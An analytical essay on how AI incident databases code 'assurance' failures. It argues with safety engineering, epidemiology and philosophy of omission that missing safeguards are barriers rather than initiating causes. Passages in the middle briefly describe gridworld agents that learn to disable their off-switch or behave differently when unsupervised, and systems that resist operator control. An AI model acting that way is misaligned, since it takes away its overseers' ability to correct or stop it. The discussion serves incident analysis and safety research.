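# Is Missing Assurance a Cause of AI Failures or a Failed Barrier?

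## What the assurance category means in AI incident records

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system harmed someone or nearly did. Researchers label the records so they can count and compare them. One set of labels sorts the technical causes of incidents into three categories: specification (the system pursued the wrong thing), robustness (unusual conditions made it malfunction) and assurance (people could not adequately monitor or control it). Assurance does not fit easily in a list of causes, because it seems to describe a missing protection more than a fault that started the incident.

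Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to read scanned prescriptions. A clinic changes its form, the model reads 0.5 mg as 5 mg, and a second program that should flag unusual doses lets the order through. A patient is hospitalized. A coder, the person who assigns labels to incidents, later reads a news story about the case. The coder could label it as robustness because the form was unfamiliar to the model, or as assurance because the dose checker missed the mistake. The coder may choose both, but then one incident adds to two totals, and nobody reading the totals can tell whether the checker caused the error or only failed to stop it.

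### Incident databases and coding

The three labels appear in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue that editors curate by hand from published reports. Its purpose is to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Its founders took the idea partly from cybersecurity, where companies and governments share one catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The editors' working definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system plays some part. The database therefore also records near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as Uber's autonomous cars running red lights (Incident 8). It held a little over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper. By June 17, 2026,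 it held 1,505, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how people's dealings with AI agents go wrong.

Incident coding means assigning each recorded incident labels from a fixed list, so that people can count how often each label applies. Without labels, it is hard to use a collection of 1,505 stories to answer questions about frequency. Paeth and colleagues say that a collection is only as useful for preventing repeats as its labels.

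How well coders can classify incidents depends a lot on the information they have. For *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers independently coded 150 production incidents in software built from several interacting AI components. They recorded the root cause of each incident separately from how it was detected and how long detection took. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they included only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, whereas coders of public databases mostly work from press coverage. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident, and their scheme has experts infer the potential and likely ones.

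The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes, or taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They also separate taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify what harm it did. Specification, robustness and assurance are categories of why an incident happened.

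### The three definitions

The scheme reached the database through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief, sorted unexpected failures of AI systems into three kinds:

- In a specification failure, the system pursues something other than what its designer or operator intended.
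- In a robustness failure, the system malfunctions because of unusual inputs or a changed environment.
- In an assurance failure, the system "cannot be adequately monitored or controlled during operation."

They credit the framework to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, and illustrate each kind with invented scenarios, most of them based on real events. For robustness, driverless taxis that brake for human faces start braking for a singer's face printed on the sides of city buses. For specification, software that runs a utility's power stations for profit wears out the turbines in a heat wave because its algorithm does not account for wear.

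Arnold and Toner's assurance scenarios differ in that something else goes wrong first. What people then fail to do, or cannot do, makes them assurance scenarios. In one, a tanker's vision system fails to sound an alarm as the ship nears floating debris, for reasons its technical teams have yet to work out, and captains have got into the habit of skipping the human lookout. In another, a program that directs ambulances in New York "inexplicably" starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens, while dispatchers watch without intervening. In the last, faulty wiring upsets an airliner's heading indicator, the autopilot banks hard, and a stabilisation feature damps the pilots' attempts to correct it.

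Two of the robustness scenarios also fit the definition of an assurance failure, at least as well as the tanker does. In one, a missile defence system mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors without human authorization. In the other, a power dispatch program shuts down several plants within seconds of receiving false data, before anyone can correct the mistake. This overlap isn't a problem for the brief's readers, since its purpose was to explain risks to policymakers and one example can illustrate more than one risk. But the brief gives no rule for choosing between the categories, which a coder would need to produce comparable records.

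### From research areas to failure types

The trouble arises partly because the scheme began as a way to divide up research. An earlier DeepMind version had only two categories, robustness and specification, with a clear test that separated them and left no room for a third. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega co-wrote, presents a set of small grid-shaped test worlds for AI agents. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent observes and learns to maximise, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers actually want. A problem is one of robustness if R and R* are the same, since the agent has the right objective but has trouble achieving it, and one of specification if they differ.

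Leike and colleagues classed some problems as specification that were later classed as assurance. In their off-switch world, an agent walks down a corridor towards a goal worth 50 points. One tile on the way has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode, and a button off the direct route disables the halting mechanism. An agent that maximises R learns to press the button, but the designers want one that ignores it, so R and R* differ. Leike and colleagues also classed the absent supervisor problem as specification. In that world, stepping on a certain tile is punished only when a supervisor is present, and the agent should behave the same either way. They left out interpretability (the study of how to understand a system's decisions) and scalable oversight (supervision of systems whose work outruns what people can check) only because these were harder to express as grid worlds.

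The assurance category was introduced the following year. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) traces the three-part breakdown to a post that Ortega, Maini and colleagues published on September 27, 2018. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, a notice from the time, quotes the post's aim as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research." *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*, a summary in Analytics India Magazine, says the post divided assurance into monitoring, which means inspecting systems to analyse and predict their behaviour, and enforcement, which means controlling and restricting them. Interruptibility, the off-switch problem, was now classified under enforcement.

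So the same problem moved from specification to assurance in under a year. That is harmless in a research agenda, since two groups can both work on off switches and nobody adds up the agendas. It matters more when people use the categories to count incidents. If a deployed system learns to disable its own stop control, that is a specification failure by the 2017 test, but Arnold and Toner mention systems that resist control in their discussion of assurance.

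In March 2021 CSET published an overview that grouped "problems in AI safety" into three categories. It described assurance as the effort to make systems that human operators can easily analyse and understand. That July, Arnold and Toner's brief on AI accidents turned the categories into types of failure. In the same month McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced that the AI Incident Database had adopted CSET's taxonomy. Arnold, Toner and McGregor helped build the taxonomy, which was also the basis for the accidents brief. A changing group of Georgetown students filled in the labels.

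Robustness and specification are research areas, meaning work that people want done, but they also serve fairly well as failure types, because a system that lacks either one sooner or later behaves badly. Assurance fits less well, because a failure type has to describe something that went wrong, and a system that nobody can monitor or control may never behave badly.

### The wording of the database field

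The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page includes the field in which coders recorded the three types. The field is titled "Causative factors within AI system", but the instruction under the title is to indicate "which, if any, of the following types of AI failure describe the incident". A type of failure can describe an incident without having caused it. In the pharmacy case, it may be accurate to say that the dose checker was useless, but coders following the instruction would not have to decide whether the useless checker caused the overdose.

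The definitions under the title differ in the same way. Robustness applies where the system operated unsafely "because of features or changes in its environment", or because of its inputs. A coder who applies it is making a causal claim, which could be wrong. Assurance applies where the system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation", a definition that includes neither a cause nor any harm. If it was true of the pharmacy's system on the day of the overdose, it was also true on all the days when every patient got the right dose.

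The field also depends heavily on the word "adequately" but gives no standard for it. A coder with only a news story to go on will be tempted to infer from the harm that the monitoring was inadequate, and by that reasoning almost every record in the database would qualify.

The phrase "within AI system" is also ambiguous. The dose checker is a separate program, and the ambulance dispatchers are people. Whether either is within the system depends on where the coder draws the system's boundary, and two careful coders could draw it differently.

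Coders could choose more than one type per incident, and did, so there are more labels than incidents. Other fields recorded some of the same information. One distinguished between systems that act with no human involved, systems whose decisions a human oversees, and systems that only advise a human who then acts. Another marked whether the incident was a near miss. In a near miss, something, somebody or luck had prevented the harm, but the AI Incident Database had no field in this scheme for recording what. CSET later produced a second edition of the scheme, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* presents as a harm taxonomy.

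### What the word covers

Arnold and Toner discuss four things in their roughly three pages on assurance: evidence that people gather before release, interpretability, monitoring, and the power to intervene. Some of these are activities, some are properties of a system, and some are safeguards that could have stopped a particular accident.

Engineers gather evidence about a system before release by testing or analysing it. They could test many older automated systems exhaustively, or prove mathematically that the systems would stay within bounds. Machine learning systems have too many possible inputs for that, so companies check a sample of decisions by hand. Arnold and Toner think these checks may show acceptable behaviour on average but reveal little about extreme cases. Test results can help prevent an accident only by leading someone to fix the system or hold it back beforehand. A company's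 rule against releasing an untested model is arguably a safeguard, but the test itself only supplies the evidence that the rule requires.

Interpretability is harder to place. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, introduce it as "a means to enable assurance" and use the word for both a field of study and a property of some systems. A model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling is interpretable because each number in the model corresponds to one of those two facts, and anyone can see which matters more. A deep neural network has millions or billions of numbers that don't individually correspond to such facts. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, written for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, gives two reasons for wanting interpretability: to predict what a model will do and to explain an accident afterwards. An explanation produced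 after an accident cannot have been a safeguard against it, and even a good prediction protects people only if someone acts on it.

Monitoring is an activity, and sometimes also a safeguard. Sidhu and colleagues find that the word is used for tracking performance during training, watching a model while testers attack it, and collecting data after release. The timing varies even after release. Filters and fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers recheck what the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs find patterns that both missed. A real-time filter can block a harmful output, while a log review a week later can only protect later users. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a coder counted each of those as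 a case of inadequate monitoring, more than a third of the incidents in that set would get the assurance label, whatever had originally gone wrong.

The ambulance dispatchers saw the strange routing and could have intervened, but didn't. One of them explained afterwards that the system had made odd decisions before and had always turned out to be right. People often stop checking machines that usually work, and this is the well-documented problem Arnold and Toner have in mind. But their definition concerns a system that people *cannot* adequately monitor or control, and these dispatchers could. A record that lists only "assurance" doesn't show whether human monitors were unable to intervene or were able to and didn't.

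The power to intervene is a property of the design, which determines whether there is a stop control and whether the system runs slowly enough for a person to use it. It becomes a safeguard when someone has the authority and time to use it. Of the four, it most plainly belongs between a fault and the harm. Arnold and Toner give three ways to lose it: the system acts in microseconds, the interface hinders the operator, or the system resists intervention, either by design or because it learned to in training.

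Later classifications have tended to separate the parts of assurance again. When Toner and Acharya searched a large map of scientific papers for safety research, they replaced assurance with interpretability alone. They put their search terms for fail-safe mechanisms under robustness, and "corrigibility", roughly a system's openness to human correction, under the heading closest to specification. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an agenda for AI safety research, includes verification in its chapter on building systems and covers monitoring and intervention in a separate chapter titled "Control".

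### Assurance in safety engineering

Aircraft and nuclear engineers used the word "assurance" in a different sense long before it appeared in AI incident records. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured when there are "good reasons to believe" that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely, for example at most once per million demands. They call the work of supporting that claim assurance. It usually produces an assurance case, a structured document that sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument from that evidence to one overall claim.

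Assurance depends on what engineers know about a system, and testing alone cannot tell them enough. Suppose they run a system for n hours and see no failure. With no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is about 50–50. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, so testing alone would take around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take more than a century. Engineers therefore also examine the design and construction for evidence that the system has few or no faults. If this makes them 95% confident that it has none, then after n hours without failure they can predict about 10n more.

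Assurance produces a belief with good reasons behind it. Writing an assurance case for an aeroplane changes how it flies only if someone finds and fixes a fault in the process. An assured system can still fail, since the claim allows for some rate of failure, and an unassured one can run for years without hurting anybody. The University of York uses the word in the same way in its guidance on human control of autonomous systems, where assurance means justified confidence in both the system and "the effectiveness and reliability of the human controls". An off switch is therefore one of the things that need assurance in York's usage, whereas the CSET scheme counts a missing off switch as an assurance failure in itself.

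Bloomfield and Rushby use different terms for the protections themselves. A fault, such as a broken component or a design mistake, produces an error, which is a wrong value or configuration inside the system. An uncaught error may become a failure, which means the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. Fault tolerance means catching errors before they become failures. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can rule out faults in machine learning components, so they want simpler "guards" to watch those components at runtime. In the pharmacy, the model's inability to read the new form is the fault, "5 mg" in the order record is the error, the wrong box of tablets on the counter is the failure, and the dose checker is a guard. In their terms, the fault *causes* the failure, while missing or unsuccessful fault tolerance *allows* it.

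This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Bloomfield and Rushby also count an oversight in the design as a fault. If the pharmacy's engineers forgot to include a dose checker, someone could call the forgetting a fault, and therefore a cause.

### Initiating cause, barrier and demand

An initiating cause is the fault or event that starts a sequence leading to harm unless something stops it. A barrier, or safeguard, is a measure meant to stop that sequence or limit its harm once it has begun. A demand is an occasion when a barrier has to act. For example, a sprinkler system is a barrier, and a fire is a demand on it. The sprinklers can be broken for ten years without consequence if no fire breaks out.

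In the pharmacy example, the misread prescription is the initiating cause and the dose checker is the barrier. The demand occurs when the wrong order reaches the checker. "Assurance was missing" can describe several different sequences of events.

Perhaps nobody had evidence that the model worked on unfamiliar forms, because the chain bought it on the strength of a demonstration and never tested it on them. That gap existed long before the demand, and it could exist without any barrier failing. Or perhaps nobody was watching, because the dose checker had been offline since a software update and no pharmacist was reading the orders. In that case, a barrier was absent when the demand came. Or perhaps the checker flagged the dose at once but nobody could act, because the order had already gone to a dispensing machine that accepts no cancellations. The control would then have failed even though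 the monitoring worked. The chain would fix the first problem with a testing programme, the second with a check that the dose checker is running, and the third with a way to cancel orders sent to the machine.

In a fourth version, a pharmacist sees the warning, remembers the last fifty false alarms and hands over the tablets. Read strictly, the database field excludes this case because the pharmacist could have stopped the order. Judging by the ambulance scenario, though, the field's designers would probably still have ticked the box.

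## How assurance codes overlap with other causes

In all three scenarios that Arnold and Toner use to illustrate assurance failure, something malfunctions before anyone fails to monitor or control it. A coder could give that earlier malfunction its own label.

In the tanker story, the vision system fails first by missing the debris, and the absence of a lookout matters only because of that failure. The miss looks like a robustness failure if the debris was unlike anything the system had encountered before. Nobody in the story knows the reason yet, so a careful coder might prefer "unknown".

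In the ambulance scenario, the routing software starts to malfunction at midnight on January 1. The timing suggests a problem with handling the new date, which would again be a robustness problem, but nobody in the scenario learns the cause. If the software had routed ambulances correctly, the dispatchers would have had nothing to correct.

The robustness, specification and assurance labels all fit the airliner crash, and the last two rest on the same fact. The autopilot's hard bank meets the definition of a robustness failure because a bad input made the system malfunction. The stabilisation feature then resists the pilots. Its engineers built it to moderate sudden inputs, but they surely didn't want it to do that here, so a coder could call this a specification failure. That resistance is also why the pilots could not control the plane, which makes it an assurance failure.

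A real crash in 2018 followed a similar course. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, faulty sensor data led an automated system on a Boeing 737 to push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane fell into the sea with 189 people on board. News reports in the record describe the pilots fighting the system until they lost control.

Failures classed as robustness problems can also involve missing assurance. In one of Arnold and Toner's robustness scenarios, a windstorm upsets the sensors at a chemical plant, the control software goes on reading "safe", and operators who have learned to trust it leave the vents open while chlorine escapes. In another, insurgents fool a targeting system by painting patterns on school buses, and human analysts order the strikes. In both scenarios people fail to catch the machine's mistake, as the ambulance dispatchers did.

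Poor monitoring hurts nobody while the system behaves well, so nearly every harmful incident that deserves the assurance label should also involve some other failure, whether or not the coder knows what it is. The exceptions would be cases where the oversight itself does the damage, such as when an operator wrongly shuts down a working system.

### What the published totals show

The AI Incident Database publishes totals for these labels: 45 incidents for specification, 35 for robustness, 22 for unknown or unclear, and 16 for assurance, which add up to 118 codes. The number of incidents appears to be 100, because the totals add up to 100 in fields where coders had to pick one answer (for example, 72 accidents, 24 unclear and 4 deliberate).

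If coders used "unknown" only by itself and left no incident blank, the other 96 codes belong to 78 incidents. That is 18 more codes than if each incident had only one.

An extra code can arise in two ways. Either a record has both specification and robustness, or it has assurance together with at least one of those. (A record with all three has two extra codes, one of each sort.) Therefore:

assurance codes that accompany another code + records with both specification and robustness = 18

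There are only 16 assurance codes, so at least 2 records must have both specification and robustness. Beyond that, the totals don't settle anything. They fit a database in which assurance never accompanies another code, and also one in which it always does:

| Codes on the record | Assurance always alone | Assurance never alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 27 | 35 |
| Robustness only | 17 | 25 |
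| Specification and robustness | 18 | 2 |
| Assurance only | 16 | 0 |
| Assurance and specification | 0 | 8 |
| Assurance and robustness | 0 | 8 |
| **Incidents** | **78** | **78** |

The even split of 8 and 8 in the last column is arbitrary, and other splits would also work.

The figure of 18 depends on the two assumptions. Coders were asked to indicate "which, if any" of the types applied, so they may have left some records blank, and each blank record would raise the figure by one. Each record on which a coder paired "unknown" with one named code would lower the figure by one.

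Individual records could settle the matter, and Paeth and colleagues note that anyone can download the database as a snapshot. Under the same assumptions, a reader would need only the number of records with both specification and robustness codes. Subtracting that number from 18 gives the number of assurance codes that appear alongside another cause.

One such record is Incident 20, a collection of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Longterm Wiki's *fatal 2018 Uber self-driving car accident in Arizona*, which holds a copy of the Tesla record under the wrong title, lists its codes as specification and robustness, without assurance. At least 2 records must have that pair anyway, so this one is compatible with both columns of the table. Counting records can also overstate overlap. Incident 20 covers several unrelated crashes, so the specification code might belong to one crash and the robustness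 code to another, in which case the codes would overlap only in the record.

Even the "always alone" column wouldn't show that missing oversight started the problem in 16 incidents. A coder might reasonably have chosen only assurance after reading about a system that nobody could stop, if the story didn't explain why it needed stopping.

The definition of this category is loose enough to fit nearly every record, but coders used it for only 16 of 100 incidents. They also marked 31 incidents as involving highly autonomous systems, where no human takes part in carrying out the action, so at least 15 of those 31 have no assurance code. Coders presumably had a narrower idea of inadequate control than the field's definition gives, and different coders may have had different ideas. Paeth and colleagues report that when CSET developed its later harm taxonomy, repeatedly revising the definitions and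 examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them.

### Separate mechanisms in the 2025 CSET study

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET paper, instead sorts incidents by how the harm came about, and separates failures of the machine from failures of the people overseeing it.

Hoffmann started from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated and studied the "chain of harm" in each, meaning the series of events between the deployment of a system and the harm. Recurring patterns in these chains gave six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse of a system against its developer's intentions, and attacks on a system. The others are unintentional:

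- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output.
- Failures of human oversight, where a team of human and machine goes wrong.
- Integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone put it.

The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. So Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had built the system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts for the six mechanisms don't add up to 200. Hoffmann says that poor model performance and failed human oversight "occur at the same time".

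Two of Hoffmann's examples show how close the categories can be. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people made errors that affected more than 19% of those in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Hoffmann presents this as an AI failure. In the other example, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people sitting English tests for somebody else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before a result counted as invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the UK government cancelled visas based on those results. Hoffmann presents this as a failure of human oversight. Someone could defend swapping the two labels, because software that flags 97% of recordings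 has almost certainly failed before anyone reviews them, and the people in Arkansas had failed to check the algorithm.

"Failure of human oversight" is still a better category than "assurance" in one respect. It applies only where a person was supposed to be overseeing the system, so a coder can use a record to rule it out. "Assurance" is harder to rule out because any system that caused harm can look inadequately controlled afterwards.

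Crashes involving driver assistance appear under both of Hoffmann's headings. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found many cases in which Autopilot returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. A driver can't control the car with so little time, so the old definition of assurance seems to fit these crashes well. Yet the coders of Incident 20 didn't apply the assurance code. They may not have known about the handovers, or they may have thought that having a driver in the car was adequate supervision.

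Hoffmann also remarks that, assuming people used the systems as instructed, the AI failures indicate that existing evaluation, risk management and assurance practices aren't good enough, that developers and deployers aren't applying them sufficiently, or both. This is reasonable as advice to policymakers, but as a coding rule it would add an assurance code to all 89 AI failures in the sample, with the failure itself as the only evidence for the code. Hoffmann also thinks that some AI failure is probably inevitable even under strong regulation and rigorous standards. If so, a single failure can't show that a system's assurance was inadequate, because a few failures would happen even with good assurance.

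### What counts as double counting

Double counting means counting one incident, or one fact about it, twice in a total. Whether putting several labels on a record leads to double counting depends on how someone adds the labels up.

The assurance code appears on 16 of the 100 incidents, or 16%. An incident can have more than one code, so the percentages for different codes need not add up to 100%.

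Dividing by the number of codes instead of the number of incidents gives assurance a share of 16 out of 118, or 13.6%. Shares of codes can mislead because an incident with two codes counts twice as much as an incident with one. They always add up to 100%, which makes them look as though they divide the blame for the incidents among the causes. If the "unknown" codes are excluded, the same 16 assurance records are 16.7% of codes and, on the earlier assumptions, 20.5% of incidents with a known type of failure.

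The distortion can become much larger. Imagine 100 incidents, of which 60 began with a specification failure and 40 with a robustness failure. Before anyone considers safeguards, the shares are 60% and 40%. Now a coder notices that no safeguard stopped any of them, and adds assurance to every record. There are now 200 codes, and the shares become:

- Specification: 60 of 200, or 30%
- Robustness: 40 of 200, or 20%
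- Assurance: 100 of 200, or 50%

Assurance makes up 50% of the assigned codes, but it applies to all 100 incidents. If an adequate safeguard would have stopped every one, better safeguards would have prevented 100% of the harm. Fixing the specification failures would still have prevented 60%. A reader who looks only at the shares of codes could wrongly conclude that weak assurance is half of all causes and that specification problems are only half as important as they seemed, even though the incidents haven't changed.

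Giving each incident a total weight of one and splitting it equally among its codes stops incidents from counting twice. In this example, the figures remain 30%, 20% and 50%, but the equal split assigns half the blame for every incident to a missing safeguard, without evidence from the incidents to support that share.

Allowing only one code per record removes the overlap but can hide other causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* concerns the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Under a separate MIT scheme, applied by machine, the record has a single risk label, "Lack of capability or robustness", and the Boeing record has the same one. Totals built from such labels count each record only once, but they leave out the safety driver who was streaming a television show, the subject of several news reports attached to the Uber record.

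Double counting one *fact* is harder to spot, because a record can have two codes for good reasons. In the pharmacy, the model misread a form and the dose checker missed the error. Those are two facts that need different repairs, so a coder who records both hasn't double counted. But suppose the coder knows only about the misreading and infers from the overdose that the monitoring must have been inadequate. The second code then adds no information, and readers can't tell from a table of totals whether a record includes evidence about the checker.

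### Why preventable fractions can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have dealt with the same arithmetic for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman introduced a model in which a disease occurs when a complete set of conditions is present. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call the complete set a sufficient cause and each of its members a component cause. The set is minimal, so if any one component is missing, that mechanism does not produce the disease. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with a slice for each component.

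*Educational note* quotes Rothman's original definition of a cause, which covers anything that "initiates or permits" the sequence leading to an effect. The definition therefore includes both a fault that causes a failure and missing fault tolerance that allows it, which Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish. In Rothman and Greenland's example, someone breaks a hip on an icy path. The component causes could include an old head injury that affected the person's balance, the choice of shoes, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail. The calculations are the same even if philosophers object to calling a missing handrail a cause.

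Rothman and Greenland's numerical example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Doesn't drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't smoke** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokes** | 4 | 12 |

Assuming the differences between the rates are entirely causal, people who both smoke and drink would have had a rate of 3 instead of 12 if they had not smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among them, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%, and the two shares add up to 142%.

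The extra comes from cases that needed both exposures. On the simplest reading of the table, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 2 needed only alcohol, 3 needed only smoking, and 6 needed the two together. Preventing either exposure would prevent those 6, so they count toward both percentages. Both percentages are correct, but it would be a mistake to treat them as parts of one whole.

The same reasoning works for incidents. A factor is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If we calculate the fraction of incidents that removing each factor would have prevented, the fractions add up to the average number of but-for causes per incident. In the example of 100 incidents, each has one original failure and one missing safeguard. If both were but-for causes every time, the fractions would be 60%, 40% and 100%, which add up to 200%. *The causal pie model*, a paper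 that recommends Rothman's approach to biologists, describes a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source, and counts this as "500% causality". Rothman and Greenland say the sum has no upper limit, because one can always find more components.

People who forget that causes overlap can underrate a cause as easily as overrate it. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that after subtracting the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because a case of cancer can have several causes. It would be the same mistake to argue that if specification and robustness explain 45% and 35% of AI incidents, missing safeguards can't matter in more than 20%.

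Finding a preventable fraction requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which an incident code doesn't establish. Paeth and colleagues warn that it is sometimes impossible to establish even that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. For an assurance code, it also requires knowing what the missing safeguard would have done if it had been in place.

It also matters *which* safeguard. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, examines the statistic that epidemiologists use for this purpose:

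attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk among the unexposed) ÷ overall risk

Researchers often read the result as the proportion of disease that would disappear if the exposure did. Levine argues that this reading means little unless someone can name an intervention that would lower the exposed group's risk to that of the unexposed group and change nothing else. Persuading people to eat differently and giving them liposuction could both reduce obesity, but they would affect mortality differently, so there is no single number of deaths that "removing obesity" would prevent. "Adequate monitoring" has the same problem. A working dose checker might have stopped nearly all of the pharmacy's overdoses, a second pharmacist might have stopped half, and a weekly review of the logs might have stopped only later ones.

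### When a code applies to every record

A broad enough category can have an attributable fraction of 100% and still be uninformative. Levine points out that a researcher could define being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report a fraction of 100%. More generally, widening the definition of an exposure raises the fraction as long as the people added have a higher risk than those still excluded. Rothman and Greenland make a similar point about a widely publicised statement in 1960 that as much as 90% of cancer had environmental causes. If "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, every case has some environmental cause and 90% was an underestimate, but by the same reasoning 100% of disease is also inherited.

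Assurance is at risk of becoming a catch-all category, because "could not be adequately monitored or controlled" may cover a missing test, an unread log, an absent stop button and a pharmacist who ignored a warning. Each additional kind of problem included raises the number of failures attributed to missing assurance.

Information theory gives a way to measure what is lost. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a code applies to a proportion p of records, learning whether it applies to a particular record provides on average

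H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For assurance, at 16%, this comes to about 0.63 bits. Specification, at 45%, provides 0.99 and robustness, at 35%, provides 0.93. At 95% a code would provide only 0.29 bits, and at 100% it would provide none, because a reader who already knows that every record has the code learns nothing by looking it up.

Discovering that every system in a database lacked a safeguard could still be important, but it wouldn't help anyone tell one incident from another. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that occurs in certain strains of fowl only when the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several strains the same yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain and considers it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes the trait to diet. Each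 farmer notices only the cause that varies on the farm. Similarly, an inspector comparing pharmacies that all use the same model, some with dose checkers and some without, would find that overdoses were associated with the missing checker. A developer comparing several models in pharmacies that all lacked checkers would find that overdoses were associated with the model.

The 0.63 bits are also a ceiling on how informative the code can be, because they measure how much it varies, not whether it varies for good reasons. Assigning assurance to 16% of records at random would produce the same figure, and two people who did this independently would agree on about 73% of records, mostly by both leaving it off. The coders surely did better than that. But if they had applied the definition as loosely as it allows, the figure would have fallen towards zero, so whatever a reader can learn from their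 16 codes depends on a stricter standard that the definition doesn't state.

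## Whether the absence of a safeguard can be a cause

A short argument would put the assurance code on every record in the AI Incident Database:

1. A factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.
2. For any incident, some possible safeguard would have stopped it.
3. Therefore missing assurance is a cause of every incident.

The first step is the but-for test. The second is hard to deny, since with enough money and imagination someone could have added a check to stop almost any fault from causing harm. But the coders evidently didn't accept the conclusion, because they applied the assurance code to only 16 of 100 incidents. The argument fails mainly because the meaning of "missing assurance" changes between the second step and the third. Philosophers have also argued for decades about problems with the first step, mostly using examples of unwatered houseplants.

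### Whether an absence can cause anything

David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical defence of the but-for idea. In *Causation* (1973), he describes a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it.

An absence can make a difference in this sense. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, accepts that a lack of food causes hunger, even though he thinks absences are not things at all. The statement "There was no food" can still be true or false, and whether someone goes hungry depends on which it is. Lewis also accepts that if absences are causes, there are far more causes than anyone would want to mention. For example, he thinks that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive, but that people seldom say so because it is irrelevant to the conversation or everyone already knows it.

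On this view, the three-step argument could be sound but not worth repeating, which is little help to a coder deciding what to write down.

Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, shows how many absences can pass the but-for test. Flora waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour, then stops, and they die. They would have lived if she had watered them, so her omission passes the test. So do the omissions of all the other neighbours, and of people on the other side of the world who have never heard of the orchids. Most people would say that Flora's omission was a cause and that the others weren't. In a similar case about a gardener, Baltimore (2011) suggests that common sense treats everyone else's failure to water the plant as a background condition. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, call the difficulty of explaining this distinction the selection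 problem.

Beebee's own solution is to deny that absences cause anything. She holds that causation relates events, and a failure to water some orchids isn't an event. It can still be true that the orchids died *because* Flora didn't water them, since they would have lived if she had. But by the same reasoning, they also died because you didn't water them. Beebee accepts this, but says it would usually be a bad explanation, because someone who asks why the orchids died probably wants to know whom to blame. So a coder who adopted her view could stop calling missing safeguards causes, but would still have to choose which ones to mention.

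McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, objects to both Lewis and Beebee. Suppose Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either. If asked, Alice would deny that Carlos's omission was a cause. If Lewis were right, she would merely find it odd to mention. Beebee says people confuse causes with explanations, but if Carlos's omission explains the death as well as Barry's does, that confusion should lead people to call both omissions causes.

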